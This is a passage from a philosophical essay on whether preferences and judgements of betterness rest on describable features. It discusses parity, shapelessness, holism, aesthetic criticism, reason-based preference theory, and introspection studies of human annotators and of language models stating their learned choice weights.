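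Even this weaker requirement goes beyond supervenience. A wife who wouldn't exchange her husband for a perfect copy is a difficult case for it. If he himself is what makes him precious to her, something explains why he is better for her than the copy, but it isn't a feature anyone else could share.

### When neither option is better

The existence claim applies only when one thing is better than another. People most often feel that they have run out of reasons when neither thing is better. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) describes a university committee that has to compare two philosophers, Aye and Bea, by the talent they have shown in their writing. The members read all of the philosophers' work, argue about it, consult experts around the world, and conclude that neither has shown more talent. To fill in the case, suppose that Aye's work is more original and Bea's is clearer.

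The obvious thought is that Aye and Bea are equally talented. We can test this with the small-improvement argument, which Ronald de Sousa introduced in 1974. Let Aye+ be Aye as she would be if she had written one more good article.

1. Neither Aye nor Bea is better than the other.
2. Aye+ is better than Aye.
3. Aye+ is not better than Bea.
4. If Aye and Bea were equally good, anything better than Aye would also be better than Bea, so Aye+ would be better than Bea.
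5. This contradicts premise 3, so Aye and Bea are not equally good.

None of the three familiar relations, "better", "worse" and "equally good", then holds between them. The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise. The critic is most likely to reject premise 1 or 3, because the committee might be mistaken. Perhaps Bea is slightly better than both Aye and Aye+, and nobody can tell.

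Chang replies with a case in which ignorance is less plausible. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup of tea, but still not better than the coffee. You seem to know everything relevant, and you are the authority on how things taste to you. Jeff McMahan suggested to her that the memory of the coffee may fade before you get to the tea, so she offers two dresses seen side by side instead. In the committee's case, she relies on the quality of the evidence. The members have positive evidence that there is no winner, rather than merely having failed to find one.

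She also gives a version that doesn't rely on anyone's verdict about a particular pair. A career in law is worse than one in philosophy if the lawyer's salary is low enough, and better if it is high enough. Chang thinks that a single dollar can't take the law career from worse to better, so there must be some salary $s$ at which it is neither. If the careers were equally good at $s$, the law career would be better at $s + \$0.50$ and worse at $s - \$0.50$, so a dollar would have taken it from worse to better. So the careers are not equally good at $s$.

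### Parity and the chaining argument

Aye and Bea could still be incomparable, meaning that no positive relation of value holds between them. Chang tries to rule this out with the chaining argument. She imagines a series of philosophers that starts with Aye, each slightly less original than the one before but otherwise the same. The series ends with Zed, who has never had an idea of his own. Zed is clearly worse than Bea, so the two are comparable.

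Chang's key principle is that when two very different things are comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect can't make them incomparable. So the philosopher one step above Zed is comparable with Bea, and so is the next, and so on up the series to Aye. But Aye is neither better nor worse than Bea, nor equally good. Chang concludes that two things can be comparable in a fourth way, which she calls parity. Her own version compares Mozart with a line of ever worse sculptors, from Michelangelo down to one called Talentlessi.

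She admits that the principle has exceptions. Suppose nobody can weigh one person's welfare against another's, so that one outcome is better than another only if somebody gains and nobody loses. If your welfare level and mine are $(10, 9)$ in one outcome and $(9, 10)$ in a second, the two outcomes are incomparable. Raising your level in the second outcome by one gives $(10, 10)$, which is better than $(10, 9)$. This small change in one respect makes the outcomes comparable, and undoing it would make them incomparable again. So she restricts the principle to cases where we can trade one consideration off against another, as a committee does with originality and clarity.

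The argument also resembles the puzzle of the heap. If taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, then a single grain is a heap. That reasoning fails because "heap" is vague. "Comparable" may be vague too, in which case Bea could be comparable with Zed but not with Aye, even though no single step in the series marks the change. Or perhaps "better" is vague, and there is no fact about whether Aye is better, just as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

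Chang's main reply is that we settle borderline cases differently from hard comparisons. Suppose Jack has to sort Herbert, whose hair is thinning, into a "bald" pile or a "not bald" pile. He may as well toss a coin, and if Jill puts Herbert in the other pile, they don't really disagree. But if Jack says that Aye is more talented than Bea and Jill denies it, they do disagree, and they can argue about whether originality matters more than clarity. Chang allows that there might be a kind of vagueness whose borderline cases are open to real argument, but she thinks anyone who believes in it needs to explain it.

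Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the chaining argument does rely on the vagueness of "is comparable with", and that Chang's defence answers only one of the two ways vagueness could undermine the argument. Jack and Jill's dispute is also weak evidence for parity in particular, because people argue just as earnestly when one candidate is better and they can't tell which. So the case that all three familiar relations can fail to hold is stronger than the case that a fourth relation takes their place.

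Whichever view is right, these cases are not counterexamples to the existence claim, because if neither candidate is better, there is no superiority to explain. Their parity also has an explanation, which is that both are good but in very different ways.

### Picking, and what a forced choice shows

The committee still has to appoint somebody. In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish two things people do in such situations. Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing* that we choose when our preferences between the options determine what we take, and we pick when we are indifferent and take one anyway. A shopper who faces two identical tins of soup has a reason to take a tin but no reason to take one rather than the other, so she has to pick if she wants soup.

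When a shopper merely picks a tin of soup, something still causes her to take that one. It may be nearer to her hand, which would explain her pick but wouldn't make the soup better. Stone, in *The Concept of Picking*, distinguishes picking from acting on a hunch, following a brute desire and tossing a coin. These distinctions help us tell whether she had a preference, because a shopper with an unexplained urge for the left-hand tin has one, while a shopper who merely picks does not.

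*Hard Choices* adds responses for cases where the options are not equal. Chang describes the difference in value between two things by whether it favours one of them and whether its size is zero.

| How Aye compares with Bea | Does the difference favour either? | Size of the difference | What the chooser does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Yes, Aye | More than zero | Chooses Aye |
| Equally good | No | Zero | Picks either |
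| On a par | No | More than zero | Commits to one, or drifts into one |
| Incomparable | There is no difference in value, not even zero | None | Plumps for one, with no reasons to guide her |

A committee that has to name one candidate might name Aye in any of these four situations, and the minutes would be the same each time. Only in the first situation is there a feature that makes Aye better.

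Several forced choices together can be even more misleading. Suppose Aye and Aye+ are both on a par with Bea. One committee has to decide between Aye and Bea and takes Aye. Another has to decide between Bea and Aye+ and takes Bea. A third compares Aye+ with Aye and rightly takes Aye+. If we read each decision as a judgement of betterness, we get

$$\text{Aye} \succ \text{Bea} \succ \text{Aye+} \succ \text{Aye},$$

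which looks like a contradiction, though none of the committees chose a worse candidate. As with Persson's three populations, no set of single scores can reproduce all three results, and single numbers can't represent parity in any case, since two numbers are always either equal or unequal. Giving each candidate a range of numbers doesn't help either, as Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* (2005).

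Small improvements can provide some evidence about which situation a judge is in. One more good article should make her prefer Aye+ if she regards Aye and Bea as equal, but she may still take Bea if she thinks they are on a par. *Hard Choices* cites experimental work by Messerli and Reuter (2016) which suggests that people make judgements of the second sort. But a judge who thinks Bea slightly better would also take Bea, and so would one who hadn't noticed the extra article. To distinguish these cases, we would have to ask the judges or run many more comparisons.

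### Preferring without a reason

A preference without a justifying reason is much easier to accept than betterness without one. On Raz's principle, a pear isn't better than a banana unless something makes it better, but Sam can prefer the pear even if nothing justifies his preference.

Raz uses this example, supposing that the pear and the banana are incomparable and that wanting something is not a reason to have it. He still thinks that wanting the pear can make it rational to take it. In *Hard Choices*, Chang objects that if Sam's desire bears on which fruit he should take, it should have counted from the start, and then the pear was better all along. If the desire doesn't bear on that, she argues, Raz can bring it in only by changing the question.

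Raz could answer that when reasons don't determine what to do, a desire may settle the choice without being one of the things compared. A coin toss can also settle it, without making the pear better. In her objection, Chang assumes that a choice can be rational only if it follows from a comparison of the options, but Raz denies this.

Chang herself thinks that when options are on a par, a person can create a reason by an act of will. Someone choosing between law and philosophy might commit herself to the financial security of a legal career. That security already counted in favour of law, but her commitment makes it an additional reason for her, and she may now have most reason to become a lawyer. Someone else with the same choice could commit himself to the intellectual excitement of philosophy and have most reason to become a philosopher. If Chang is right, neither has made a mistake, and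 no one could work out which career either of them had most reason to take by comparing the two careers feature by feature.

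## Whether the features that make something better can be described

If something makes one option better than another, whether anyone can describe it depends on which words they may use and what the description must achieve. A demanding but useful test is whether a stranger could sort new cases correctly using only the description.

### Three grades of describability

In the painkiller case, Answer A is better because it states the dose limit. That description contains no evaluative words, and someone who cared nothing for patients could use it to sort other answers. We can describe some other better-making features only in evaluative words. One remark may be better than another because it is less cruel, or one dancer's entrance better than another's because it is more graceful. "Less cruel" is more informative than "better", but only to someone who can already recognise cruelty. Sometimes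 we don't have even an evaluative word for the feature. The violin teacher who hears that one pupil's timing is better may be able to show the difference only by playing the phrase both ways.

We may be able to use non-evaluative words to describe a feature that makes something better, or we may need evaluative words, or we may only be able to convey it by pointing to the case. The feature exists in all three situations.

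Philosophers call concepts such as "cruel" and "graceful" thick, because they combine evaluation with description. "Good", "bad" and "right" are thin by comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces the term "thick" to Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Roberts's *Shapelessness and the Thick* (2011) illustrates the difference with reviews of a film of *Brideshead Revisited*. Calling the film bad is a thin evaluation. The reviewer who called it dull and perfunctory also condemned it, but he told readers more about what was wrong with it.

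R. M. Hare thought that we could split a thick concept, such as tact, into a neutral description and an evaluation. On his view, an act is tactful if it has certain neutral features and is good because it has them. A stranger could then learn to spot these features and sort tactful acts from tactless ones without sharing our approval. Critics find this implausible, and Roberts's examples help show why. It can be tactful to slip out of a conversation unnoticed, but also to stay and draw attention to yourself. Interrupting someone may be impolite, yet it can be tactful if it stops him from making a blunder. It is hard to think of a neutral description that fits all these acts and no tactless ones.

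Roberts thinks these doubts defeat Hare's analysis but not every analysis of the same general kind. "Tactful" might mean that an act is good because of *some* features concerning other people's feelings, without specifying which. Then a complete neutral list of those features could exist even if nobody who uses the word knows it.

### McDowell on shapelessness

John McDowell argued in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981) that there may be no such list. His targets were Hare and J. L. Mackie. He took both to hold that when we call something cruel, we detect a neutral feature of it and respond with an attitude. As Roberts reconstructs it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

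1. If Hare and Mackie are right, cruel acts have some neutral feature in common.
2. An outsider who didn't share our attitude could then learn to pick out cruel acts by looking for that feature.
3. It is not plausible that an outsider could do this.
4. A ready explanation is that cruel acts have no such feature in common.

Supervenience is compatible with the fourth step. It requires a neutral difference wherever there is a difference in cruelty, but McDowell points out that it doesn't have to be the *same* difference each time. Margaret Little's examples of cruelty include kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party. Each of these differs in neutral ways from a similar act that isn't cruel, but the differences may have nothing in common except that they make an act cruel. We can't define cruel acts as those that cause pain, because a doctor who performs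 a spinal tap causes pain too.

McNaughton and Rawling compare cruel acts to tin openers in *Descriptivism, Normativity and the Metaphysics of Reasons*. Every tin opener is a physical object, but physics has no notion of purpose, so someone using only the vocabulary of physics would see no reason to group tin openers together. Similarly, someone using only neutral words might be able to describe every cruel act in full and still not see why they belong together. We could invent a neutral-sounding word for the whole group, but McDowell suspects that only people who had already mastered "cruel" could learn it.

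The fourth step is inferred as an explanation of the third, but there are other possible explanations. The outsider might fail because the neutral pattern is very complicated. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen distinguishes two readings of McDowell's thesis. The weaker is that no neutral description is part of the *meaning* of "cruel". The stronger is that cruel acts fit no neutral pattern at all, not even one that we could discover only by investigation. If only the weaker claim is true, someone might one day find a neutral description of cruelty that ordinary speakers don't know, much as chemists found one for water.

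Väyrynen finds no direct argument for the stronger claim in the literature. The boldest conclusion he has seen explicitly defended is Simon Kirchin's, that the evaluative is shapeless *for all we know*. Kirchin imagines a young child who badly wants some chocolate. Not sharing yours might be cruel, but it might be kind if you are worried about her teeth, and kinder still to share it after all if someone has just hurt her feelings. He thinks such variations could continue indefinitely. They show that a short neutral definition of "kind" would fail. It is much harder to show that the exceptions never end, because a long but finite list would look the same as an endless one to anyone who had examined only part of it.

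Väyrynen also doubts that any of this is special to evaluation. We seem unable to say which experiences are painful without relying on the idea of pain, and philosophers have struggled to define even "horse" and "red" in independent terms. McDowell might accept this, because he thinks that even continuing a series of numbers depends on inclinations we acquire in training. But nobody concludes from our trouble with "horse" that nothing makes an animal a horse, so our inability to define "cruel" is weak evidence that there is no feature for a definition to capture.

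### The argument from patterns

A well-known reply to McDowell and his followers appeals to the way we learn evaluative words. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, direct it at particularists. Its main steps are these:

1. We learn words such as "right" and "cruel" from a finite number of examples.
2. We then apply them to cases we have never met, and can do so correctly.
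3. We could not do this unless the examples and the new cases had something in common for us to pick up.
4. What they have in common must be a pattern in their non-evaluative features.
5. So the evaluative is not shapeless.

Simple arithmetic supports premise 3. Suppose acts differ in only 20 neutral features, each either present or absent. There are then $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, kinds of act. If someone had labelled each kind "cruel" or "not cruel" by tossing a coin, a child who had memorised the labels for a thousand kinds would do no better than chance on the rest. Supervenience would still hold, as it did for the table filled in by rolling a die. But children do much better than chance on new cases, so the real verdicts can't be arbitrary in this way.

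The first two premises are hard to deny. People agree about what is cruel in a great many ordinary cases, including ones they have never discussed, although they disagree about others.

Particularists sometimes answer the third premise with an idea they take from Wittgenstein. *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton 2002) summarises it as the idea that a person can genuinely go on applying a concept in the same way even if nobody can explain, without using that concept, what applying it in the same way consists of. This is a good answer to anyone who demands a rule, but the third premise requires only something in common, and particularists can say that cruel acts have their cruelty in common.

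The argument therefore depends on the fourth premise. Jackson, Pettit and Smith illustrate how neutral information guides our verdicts. We hear that someone broke a promise, and judge that she acted wrongly. Then we learn that she had to break it to save a life, and we change our minds. Later we learn that many more people died because she broke it, so we return to our first verdict.

Particularists can accept all of that story. It shows that the verdict in each case depends on neutral facts, but not that all wrong acts share a neutral pattern. On their view, a child learns to see the evaluative similarity itself, partly by learning how "cruel" connects with other evaluative words. McDowell compares moral knowledge to perception. He thinks a good person knows what to do by seeing situations in a distinctive light, without applying universal principles.

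A critic will ask how the child does this. We can describe her brain, and the light and sound that reach her, in neutral terms, so there must be some regular connection between that input and what she ends up calling cruel. Particularists can accept this and add that the connection depends on her own responses, such as what hurts or shames her. Someone without those responses might never see why the acts belong together, just as someone with no sense of humour might never see what good jokes have in common.

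Frank Jackson's position allows for much of this. According to McNaughton and Rawling, he builds the neutral counterpart of "right" by fully describing every possible right act and joining the descriptions with "or". He grants that the result may be infinitely long, and that in practice we may need ethical language to pick out the similarities within it. He also counts a similarity as descriptive even if it stands out only because of its relation to the people who use the word. By this generous standard, "what people brought up as we were would call cruel" may well be a descriptive pattern. But it fails the sorting test, because a stranger could apply it only by asking us.

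### Whether a learnable pattern must be statable

The patterns argument makes a strong case that there is something to learn, but it doesn't show that anyone can state what they have learned. Most people can recognise a friend's face in a crowd, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. Pettit, who co-wrote the patterns argument, writes elsewhere about rules that we seem to follow but may be unable to define, such as those for judging that something is a game or is crimson. We define a word using other words, which we also need to understand, so at some point we have to rely on words that we apply without a definition.

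But judgements that people make immediately may still fit a pattern that can be described, even if no one has described it yet. Native speakers can hear at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, often without being able to say which rule it breaks, and linguists have since written down many of the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports that generalists, who defend moral principles, use this comparison with grammar against McDowell's appeal to perception.

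Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that a wise person could not judge new cases so reliably unless a finite number of considerations mattered and affected each other in regular ways. Mark Schroeder replies that we regularly gain knowledge in other areas without principles, and that McKeever and Ridge overestimate how far practical wisdom extends. Other particularists add that a moral skill can cover a wide range of cases and still fail in an entirely new one. That seems true of people, and it weakens McKeever and Ridge's argument considerably. If nobody is reliable everywhere, we don't need a complete set of principles to explain why some people are reliable in most of the situations they meet.

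### Holism and fixed lists of features

Even if we could describe each feature that makes something better, we might not be able to list features that do so in every case. Dancy defends holism about reasons, the view that a feature which counts in favour of something in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, the humour of a remark is often a reason to make it, but if the remark would also be offensive, its humour may be no reason at all, and is sometimes a reason to keep quiet. Circumstances can also strengthen or weaken a reason without reversing it, as when a joke is especially welcome because the mood is too sombre.

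We can state exactly what this does to a fixed list. Let $f = 1$ if a speech contains a joke and $f = 0$ if it doesn't, and let $s = 1$ at a funeral and $s = 0$ at a wedding. A list that gives each feature one weight scores a speech as

$$V = af + bs.$$

If the joke improves the wedding speech, $a$ must be positive. If it spoils the eulogy, $a$ must be negative. No value of $a$ does both. But suppose we add a term for the combination:

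$$V = af + bs + cfs.$$

The joke now contributes $a$ at the wedding and $a + c$ at the funeral. With $a = 2$ and $c = -5$, it adds two points to the wedding speech and subtracts three from the funeral speech.

So holism rules out lists that give each feature the same weight everywhere, but not lists that also state the conditions under which a feature's weight changes. Generalists have made this point against Dancy, and cite Kant as a precedent. On one reading, Kant thought that someone's happiness counts in favour of an action only when the happiness, and the means of getting it, are morally permissible, so whether happiness counts varies with context but follows a rule. Dancy replies that if holism about reasons is true, it would be a "cosmic accident" if reasons also fitted a set of principles. Whether it would be an accident depends on what value is. If goodness simply were pleasure without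 malice, we should expect a principle with an exception built into it.

The number of conditions is a more practical difficulty. Twenty features form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and any of these might need its own term. Particularists suspect that no finite set of terms would be enough. The funny remark doesn't establish that, but it shows that a short list is likely to be wrong somewhere.

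Stating the conditions can also bring evaluative words back in. In his half of *Particularism and Moral Theory*, Garrett Cullity gives the example of enjoyment. The fact that someone would enjoy doing something is usually a reason for her to do it, but not if what she enjoys is humiliating people. Counting only "non-sadistic enjoyment" would not exclude every case like this, because some malice is not sadistic, and people can also enjoy watching harm without malice, or enjoy pointless destruction. Cullity thinks the only succinct way to exclude all of these is to use an evaluative phrase, such as "innocuous enjoyment". Someone who already understands "innocuous" can use a list that includes this phrase, but the list no longer describes the feature in neutral words.

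Roger Crisp draws a more hopeful conclusion from such cases. He thinks that dishonesty always counts against an action, although some lies, such as those told in a game of bluff, aren't dishonest. A list of thick features might therefore have fixed weights even if no neutral list could. Dancy disagrees, and holds that almost all thick features vary too. Rebecca Stangl takes a middle position, arguing that vices always count against an act but that a virtue can occasionally help to make one wrong, as when mercy leads a judge to be unjust. Cullity argues that some neutral features vary and others don't. If he is right, we have to consider each feature separately.

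### Criticism of art

Art criticism is a good test of these ideas because a critic's job is to describe what makes one work better than another, and readers can check those descriptions against the works. Frank Sibley's *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959) deals with words such as "graceful", "delicate", "garish" and "balanced". Anyone with normal eyesight can see that a line is curved or a colour is pale, but seeing that a picture is delicate also takes taste, or what Sibley calls perceptiveness.

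Sibley argues that no set of neutral features is enough to guarantee that an aesthetic word applies. Aesthetic words differ in this way from a word like "intelligent". If someone grasps new ideas quickly and solves hard problems, these facts count towards his being intelligent and never against it, and with enough such facts we would have to agree that he is. Pale colours and slender lines often make a picture delicate, but they can just as easily make it insipid, and adding more features to the list doesn't remove that risk. Sibley does accept that neutral features can rule out an aesthetic word. If a painting consists of a few bars of very pale blue and grey, we can be sure without seeing it that it isn't garish.

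Sibley thinks that a picture's delicacy depends on its exact lines and colours, and that a small change to one of them can destroy it. So on his view a picture's neutral features make it delicate, although we cannot give a general description, in neutral words, of which pictures are delicate. A critic could say about Sibley, as Väyrynen says about McDowell, that he may be right about what we can learn from the meaning of "delicate", but that a patient investigator might still find a pattern.

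In *Critical Communication* (1949), Arnold Isenberg argues that no purely neutral statement about a work could commit us in advance to liking it more. On the usual theory, a critic supports a verdict about a picture with a reason, and relies on a general norm to connect the two. Isenberg takes an example from the art historian Ludwig Goldscheider, who praises El Greco's *The Burial of Count Orgaz* by describing how the outline of the foreground figures rises and falls like a violent wave. If this were an argument, its norm would have to be that pictures with wavelike outlines are better. Nobody believes that, since a worthless picture could have the same sort of outline.

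He thinks the critic uses words to point things out in the picture. A reader follows the outline across the canvas and sees something she had missed, and what she sees supports the verdict. The word "wavelike" conveys very little unless she has the picture in front of her.

Monroe Beardsley defended the older theory in *On the Generality of Critical Reasons* (1962). He accepted that a feature can help one work and harm another, but thought a few general merits, such as unity, intensity and complexity, could explain this. The wavelike outline might be good in El Greco's picture because it unifies the figures. This resembles Crisp's reply to Dancy and has the same drawback. "Unified" is more informative than "good", but we often have to look at the picture to find out whether it applies.

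If Isenberg is even partly right, a comparison can convey something that a description can't. When the violin teacher plays the phrase both ways, she changes only the timing, so her pupils know what to listen for. Two chatbot answers usually differ in dozens of ways, so when an annotator picks one, nobody else can tell which differences led to the choice.

### Guarini's networks

Particularists can also look to machines for an example of learning from cases without principles. Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how people do this, and the philosopher Marcello Guarini tested the idea in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006). He gave small networks simple descriptions of cases in which one person kills another or allows another to die, with various motives and consequences. Each case in the training set came with a verdict, acceptable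 or unacceptable. During training, a program adjusts the strengths of a network's connections until its outputs match the verdicts. Nobody supplied a moral principle, but the trained networks could classify cases that were not in the training set.

This supports the claim that one can learn a moral distinction from examples without first having a principle, but it doesn't support shapelessness. The inputs were neutral descriptions, and a trained network is a mathematical function that anyone could write out in full, so the networks must have picked up some neutral pattern, at least within this small set of cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could count that in their favour. But the function would be a long list of connection strengths, from which a reader would learn very little about why one killing is acceptable and another isn't.

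Guarini had also built every case the networks received from a few ingredients, such as the motive and the consequences, so he had decided in advance which features could matter. Particularists say that nobody can do this for moral life in general.

Guarini was more doubtful that networks of this kind could explain how people *change* their verdicts. Suppose someone thinks that letting a person die is acceptable in one case but not in another, and a friend tells her that the two cases are alike. To answer, she has to find a difference between them that matters or revise one of her verdicts. He argued that this kind of reflection is hard to understand without some appeal to principles. A person who can sort cases but can't say anything about why she sorts them as she does could answer her friend only by sorting the two cases again.

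## Whether people know which features moved their preference

A person who can sort cases but can't explain her sorting may still be responding to particular features. Standard rational choice theory gives little help in finding them because it takes her ranking of the options as given. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, try to explain how such rankings form, and their theory defines exactly what it means for features to move a person's preference.

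### A preference as a comparison of properties

Dietrich and List suppose that a person forms a preference by focusing on some of the options' properties and ignoring the rest. Call the set of properties that motivate her $M$. She also has a weighing relation, written $\geq$, which ranks combinations of properties. She likes $x$ at least as much as $y$ exactly when the motivating properties that $x$ has rank at least as high as those that $y$ has:

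$$x \succsim_M y \iff \{P \in M : x \text{ has } P\} \;\geq\; \{P \in M : y \text{ has } P\}.$$

In the painkiller case, let $L$ be the property of stating the dose limit and $W$ the property of being warm. Answer A has only $L$ and Answer B has only $W$. Suppose the annotator ranks the combinations $\{L, W\} > \{L\} > \{W\} > \varnothing$, where $\varnothing$ means neither property.

| What motivates her | Which of these A has | Which of these B has | Her preference |
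|---|---|---|---|
| The limit and warmth | The limit | Warmth | A |
| The limit only | The limit | None | A |
| Warmth only | None | Warmth | B |
| Neither | None | None | Indifferent |

Her weighing relation is the same in every row. If she prefers B on a day when she is in pain, she may have the same priorities as usual and just not be thinking about the limit. Dietrich and List hold that a person's weighing relation stays stable while her preferences change with whatever motivates her at the time. Because the relation ranks whole combinations of features, a joke can raise the rank of a wedding speech and lower the rank of a eulogy.

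Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, prove that a single weighing relation can reproduce someone's preferences in all her possible states of motivation if and only if she meets two conditions. First, she must be indifferent between options that have the same motivating properties. Second, if a new property starts to motivate her but neither option has it, her preference between them must not change. For example, if an annotator prefers answer A to answer B and then begins to care about diagrams, she should still prefer A if neither answer has one. The proof assumes that if two sets of properties could each motivate her, so could the set of properties they share.

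The first condition is a supervenience principle, since it allows a preference between two options only if they differ in some motivating property. So the theory assumes without proof that preferences rest on features, and works out what follows.

The second condition seems to have counterexamples. A diner prefers McDonald's to a vegan restaurant. He then starts to care whether dinner comes with Bordeaux wine and switches to the vegan restaurant, though neither place serves wine. Dietrich and List answer that a second property, the sophistication of the food, must have begun to motivate him too. That is plausible here, but an analyst who can always add another property can protect the condition from any evidence. Dietrich and List accept that the theory needs further assumptions before anyone can test it, and show that quite weak assumptions are enough. Suppose we assume that at most three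 properties motivate a person at once. She can then sort options into at most $2^3 = 8$ levels, so someone who ranked nine answers with no ties would refute the assumption.

A harder problem is telling which properties belong in $M$. Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, imagines someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of its taste, when the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. If we put only the colour of the cup in $M$, we still predict her preference correctly. Likewise, we could explain the choice of Answer A by its shortness alone. Schwarz suggests that Dietrich and List could define the motivating properties as the person's reasons, but then the theory presupposes her reasons, so we can't use it to find them.

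To find out whether a cup's colour affects someone's preference, we could offer her tea in a red cup or ask her. Dietrich and List warn that the weighing relation "need not be directly cognitively accessible" to the person who has it, so we need experiments to test whether asking works.

### Explanations that miss the cause

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the causes of their judgements. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes one experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. They explained their choices by differences they thought they saw between the stockings, and nobody mentioned position.

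So no real difference in quality could have caused the choices, but the explanations may not have been entirely wrong. Perhaps people looked from left to right and the last pair they handled seemed softest. Then "it felt softer" would correctly report the impression that led to the choice, even though that pair was no softer. The explanation would leave out only what produced the impression.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) asked participants to pick the more attractive of two photographed faces. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they often gave confident explanations, and some cited details that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

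Wu repeated the experiment with chatbot answers. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs. After four of these comparisons, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and asked them to justify the choice. They failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 people missed all four. One participant had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

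Many of these people may have had no firm preference, since they agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. A swap also tests whether people remember what they chose. An annotator could know why she is picking A and forget a page later, and some of Wu's participants did write justifications that fitted their original choice. The firmer result is that people can write a convincing rationale for a choice they never made. Wu could not distinguish these rationales from genuine ones by their length or the time people took, so developers shouldn't assume that a fluent rationale is true.

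Asking for reasons can also change the preference. In 1991 Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. The ratings of students who simply tasted the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Among students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, the correlation was 0.11. Wilson and Schooler thought that people list whatever reasons come easily to mind and then adjust their liking to match. Students may like different jams than experts do, so this doesn't prove that the second group got their own tastes wrong. It does suggest that a rationale may accurately describe a preference that the person formed only because they were asked to explain it.

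Jonathan Haidt and colleagues used the term "moral dumbfounding" for keeping a moral verdict after running out of reasons for it. In their best-known story, an adult brother and sister sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, tell nobody and come to no harm. Many people called this wrong and cited birth defects or emotional damage. When the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled out both, they couldn't find another reason but didn't change their minds. Haidt took this as evidence that moral verdicts come from quick intuitions and that reasoning mostly justifies them afterwards.

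Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman replied in 2015 that many people don't believe the story. Someone who doubts that incest between siblings could be safe still has harm as her reason, even if the interviewer has told her it doesn't count. Others think incest is wrong whether or not it harms anyone, which is also a reason. After accounting for both beliefs, Royzman and his colleagues found hardly anyone who was truly dumbfounded. Their reply weakens the claim that these people had no reasons, but it doesn't show that the reasons people gave caused their verdicts.

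### Comparing stated weights with choices

Researchers can check people's reports more directly if they control the features of the options. Suppose each option has numerical scores $x_i$ for attributes such as size and location. The simplest model of someone's choices is

$$\Pr(x \text{ chosen over } y) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i\,(x_i - y_i)\Big),$$

where $w_i$ is the weight she gives to attribute $i$ and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. After enough choices, an analyst can estimate the weights and compare them with the ones she says she used.

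In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices between homes to rent or between movies. Each option had nine attributes, which the researchers varied from one choice to the next. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. Only 40% of them had added up all the attributes, though earlier researchers had assumed that everyone does. Morris and colleagues therefore also fitted models of common shortcuts, such as looking at just one attribute.

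The stated and fitted weights correlated on average at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and at 0.57 in the study of movies. About half the people choosing homes had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding such people lowered the correlations only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes. The average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher.

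The participants might have inferred their weights from the choices they remembered, as an outsider could from seeing those choices. To test this, the researchers showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for reporting that person's weights accurately. The observers' correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for movies, although the participants had earned nothing for accuracy. So people seem to know something about their own weights that observers can't infer from their choices. The participants were worse at saying how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% named the right method, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

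*From Weights to Words* (2026) provides similar evidence from experiments with 450 people facing moral dilemmas and 449 choosing movies. A program inferred each person's preferences from their choices and described them in ordinary language, and the person could then edit the description. The edits improved the program's predictions of choices it had not used, which suggests that people know something about their own priorities.

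These results are compatible with those of the stockings study. Morris and colleagues gave people a list of the attributes that mattered and told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose. In the stockings study, no list named position on the table as an attribute. People may be good at reporting the features they deliberately weigh but poor at noticing influences they would never regard as reasons. An annotator comparing two chatbot answers falls between the two studies, because she knows what she is looking for but has no list.

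### Asking language models for their reasons

Language models that act as judges can also produce rationales. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) adapted the comparison of weights to OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 characters, each shopping for something different, and gave each character five randomly drawn weights. One might want a small flat with low ceilings, for example. They trained the models on 50 choices by each character without showing them the weights. They then estimated the models' weights from new choices and asked the models to state them in separate conversations, so that a model could not infer its weights from a choice it had just made. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses the same precaution.

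The stated and fitted weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models were not just guessing what most shoppers want. When the researchers also trained the models on correct reports for half the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

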